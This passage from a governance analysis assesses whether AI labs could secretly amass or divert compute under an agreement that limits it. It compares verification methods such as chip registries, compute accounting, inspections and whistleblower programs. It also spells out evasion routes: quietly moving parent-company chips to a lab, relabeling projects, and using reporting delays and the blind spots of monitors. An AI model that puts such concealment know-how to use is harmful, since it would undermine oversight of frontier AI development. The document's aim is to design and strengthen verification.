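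Chips that the worldwide count leaves out, such as Meta's MTIA, could add as much as 2 million H100e, and estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by about 400,000. But these chips are not all equally useful to a lab hiding compute, since Meta has its own chips and most of Huawei's are in China.

Deciding who has the chips leaves more room for error. About 3.4 million H100e of Nvidia's chips have no named owner, and 100,000 H100e is only 3% of that. Most smuggled chips belong in this group, because their sales were recorded, but not to the companies that ended up with them. The estimates for named owners are also imprecise. An error of one percentage point in a company's share of Nvidia's 2025 sales outside China changes its estimate by about 87,000 H100e.

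We can know who owns the chips without knowing who uses them. Besides the compute the five leading US labs were using, 6 million to 10 million H100e were running for other companies and purposes at the end of 2025, mostly in data centers whose owners rarely name their customers.

A lab's undisclosed use of its parent company's chips would be the hardest to detect. If Google had moved 5% of its 3.42 million running H100e to DeepMind, the lab would have gained about 171,000. At 40% of their rated speed, those chips could perform about 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, roughly what GPT-6 Astra took. Google's purchases, electricity capacity and cloud contracts could all have stayed the same. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share at 32% to 67%, a range seven times as wide as this five-point shift.

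A lab that rents its compute can make the same kind of change on a smaller scale. Epoch AI estimates that research and development used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, or around 900,000 H100e. Moving a tenth of the rest from answering users to training would have added 84,000 H100e to research, possibly without changing OpenAI's cloud bill.

The labs would have to agree on what they were limiting before anyone could call such a move a violation. Westover and Sheffield say the simplest rule would count all of an AI company's work as improving capabilities. They prefer a narrower definition, so that companies can spend the remaining compute on safety research and on serving outside users. They would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI progress, and they think activities that use little compute hardly matter. Their definition also has to hold up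 when companies relabel their projects to get around it. A lab could use the definition to decide what to declare, but checking the declaration would require information from inside the data center.

### Could a lab keep a large fleet secret?

An undeclared fleet of 100,000 H100e would probably be hard to hide. It would take about 39,500 GB200s, which would cost roughly $2 billion, including their share of the racks and networking, and need about 83 MW of IT power. Only a few companies make such chips in quantity. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* shows that the five hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute, so most large fleets have an owner that publishes audited accounts. Lenders want to know what they are financing, and any of the many people who build, supply and run a data center might talk.

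However, many chip buyers are private companies that publish nothing, Nvidia sells mostly through intermediaries, and public accounts come out months after the events they describe.

There is some evidence for both sides. Leaked figures for Anthropic's compute spending were within about 10% of the amounts it later filed, and the largest alleged smuggling operations ended in indictments or press investigations. But the leaks were about total spending, which wouldn't show what the chips were used for. Investigators have documented about 282,000 H100e of possible smuggling, less than half of Epoch AI's median estimate for the total. DeepSeek attracted more scrutiny than almost any other lab, yet nearly two years later estimates of its chips still differed by a factor of five.

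Suppliers can lose track too, as with the roughly 50,000 GPUs that Megaspeed reportedly imported but Nvidia didn't find at its sites.

Audited accounts have been more useful for tracking spending than for counting chips. Anthropic's prospectus revealed commitments at least 1.8 times as large as its public announcements, so big contracts are eventually disclosed. A fleet of 100,000 H100e would be harder to spot. Renting it at $1.30 per H100e-hour would cost about $1.1 billion a year, or 5% of what Anthropic was spending by mid-2026. The accounts would include that payment, but an outsider couldn't separate it from the rest.

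Estimates are quite uncertain even for SpaceX, which is now a public company and has disclosed power figures for its sites. Its prospectus implied about 1.07 million H100e, while Epoch AI put the fleet at around 1.4 million by September 2026. Chips added since the prospectus may explain much of the difference. SpaceX's accounts combine cloud rental with other infrastructure costs, so Epoch AI could only narrow SpaceXAI's compute from rentals and smaller sites to between 30,000 and 120,000 H100e.

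Delay may be the most serious weakness of outside estimates, because a training run can finish within 90 days. Anthropic disclosed its June 30 commitments on October 26, almost four months later. In *The Epoch Brief* that same month, Stewart (2026) summarized trade data on smuggling through Malaysia, but the data covered shipments from 2024 and 2025. Evidence like this could help punish a violation but would usually arrive too late to stop one.

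There is no public evidence that a leading US lab has ever hidden a fleet of 100,000 H100e. Because so much else has leaked, this is some evidence that none has, though a well-hidden fleet would not appear in the public record. Secretly building a second fleet the size of Anthropic's would mean spending tens of billions of dollars without anyone noticing, which seems very unlikely. The record is much weaker evidence against a hidden fleet of a few tens of thousands of chips, especially at a company that already owns millions.

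### Chip registries and chain of custody

Researchers have been working on better checks since at least 2023. Most start from arms control, where inspectors have also faced gaps between what a country declares and what it has. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how well nuclear inspections have worked. One system for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. Governments then strengthened the system, partly by making it easier for inspectors to visit suspicious sites.

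Baker found no known major failures in the strongest systems. This record is encouraging but limited, because those systems had faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations. A verifier who checked every chip at a lab's declared sites could still repeat the early nuclear inspectors' mistake of relying on declarations.

For AI, Baker outlines a way of accounting for advanced chips that would help inspectors detect any going to undeclared locations. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also favor tracking chips over searching for secret data centers, because the supply chain is narrow and a covert data center may be hard to find. Inspectors would count the chips at each site and install cameras to check that none were removed. Chips could eventually report their own locations by measuring how long signals take to reach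 servers around the world, but this would require chips that are harder to tamper with.

A registry that tracked chips by serial number from the factory onward would catch unrecorded chips by counting production directly, and misattributed chips by recording every transfer. Revenue estimates rely on an average price and can't catch either.

But the registry would have to be very complete. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100e in 2026, and 100,000 is 0.4% of that. If broken, retired or misplaced chips left 1% of the year's production unaccounted for, the gap would be 230,000 H100e. The registry would also miss chips sold before it started unless owners declared them and inspectors checked.

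Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest checking chips' movements against customs records and large payments. They cite Blue Lantern, a US program that checks military exports before licensing and again after shipment. A similar check on a chip sold through a distributor would show whether the stated buyer still had it. The forum post *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes using purchase monitoring modeled on anti-money-laundering rules to find undeclared data centers. These measures would mainly help with misattributed chips, because they depend on a recorded sale or shipment.

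Wasil and colleagues also propose measuring electricity use, but they warn that rough measurements may catch only large violations. An extra 83 MW would be obvious at an empty warehouse but harder to notice at SpaceX's sites near Memphis, where it would be less than a tenth of the power the company reports.

### Checking what known chips do

Tracking a chip to a building doesn't show what it is computing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say a verifier has two separate problems, accounting for how known data centers are used and showing that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips. They describe satellite images and open-source information, which many outside estimates depend on, as less robust supplements to stronger methods.

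Compute accounting is one of the main ideas for known data centers. The operator logs what its chips did, and the verifier confirms enough of the log to show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning some of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust.

Anthropic's estimated fleet provides about 2.6 billion H100e-hours in 90 days, and a run of 10²⁶ operations at 40% of rated speed takes about 35 million of them. To rule out such a run, the verifier would have to account for almost 99% of the fleet's time, including idle time. For a limit of 10²⁵ operations, the figure would be more than 99.8%.

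*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify rules for data centers within a few years if they tried seriously. One scheme would need special monitoring hardware and a jointly verified data center to run private checks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes another source of raw evidence about what clusters are doing, but says that preventing undeclared compute is "fully outside" its scope.

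*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft of a scheme that could be added to existing hardware, has the same limitation. A commenter objected that the scheme would fail if a government and its companies could build data centers without the verifier knowing. The reply agreed that this was a very important problem but treated it as out of scope, and suggested that the solution was more political than technical.

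Whistleblowers and interviews may be the most useful source in the short term, because they could expose all three gaps without new hardware. Wasil and colleagues point to the US securities regulator's whistleblower program. In 2016 three people exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of up to $58 billion a day of customers' money and received $83 million in awards. Baker and colleagues are less sure how well this would work for AI, since it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A team that quietly reassigns existing chips could be much smaller than one that builds a data center.

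| Measure | Gap it would mainly close | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry starting at the factory | Unrecorded and misattributed chips | Cooperation from chip makers and owners |
| Customs, payment and post-delivery checks | Misattributed chips | Access to commercial records |
| Inspections and chip counts | Misattributed chips | Entry to data centers; could start immediately |
| Location checks built into chips | Misattributed chips | Chips that are harder to tamper with |
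| Compute accounting and network monitoring | Undisclosed use | New hardware and several years' work |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | All three | Legal protection and staff willing to talk |

Labs have begun to allow limited inspection. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on extensive access inside the company. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. The inspection was not about chip use, but an inspector checking compute would probably face the same restriction. A rival lab would then have to trust the inspector's conclusion without seeing the logs behind it.

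In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has since proposed reporting how a lab divides its compute among different uses, which no outside estimate can measure. It also plans to give evaluators from several organizations long-term access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators could check the reported split against internal records and notice if chips moved from one use to another. They would be less likely to learn about chips that Anthropic had left out of those records, so another lab would still want a count that started with the chip makers.
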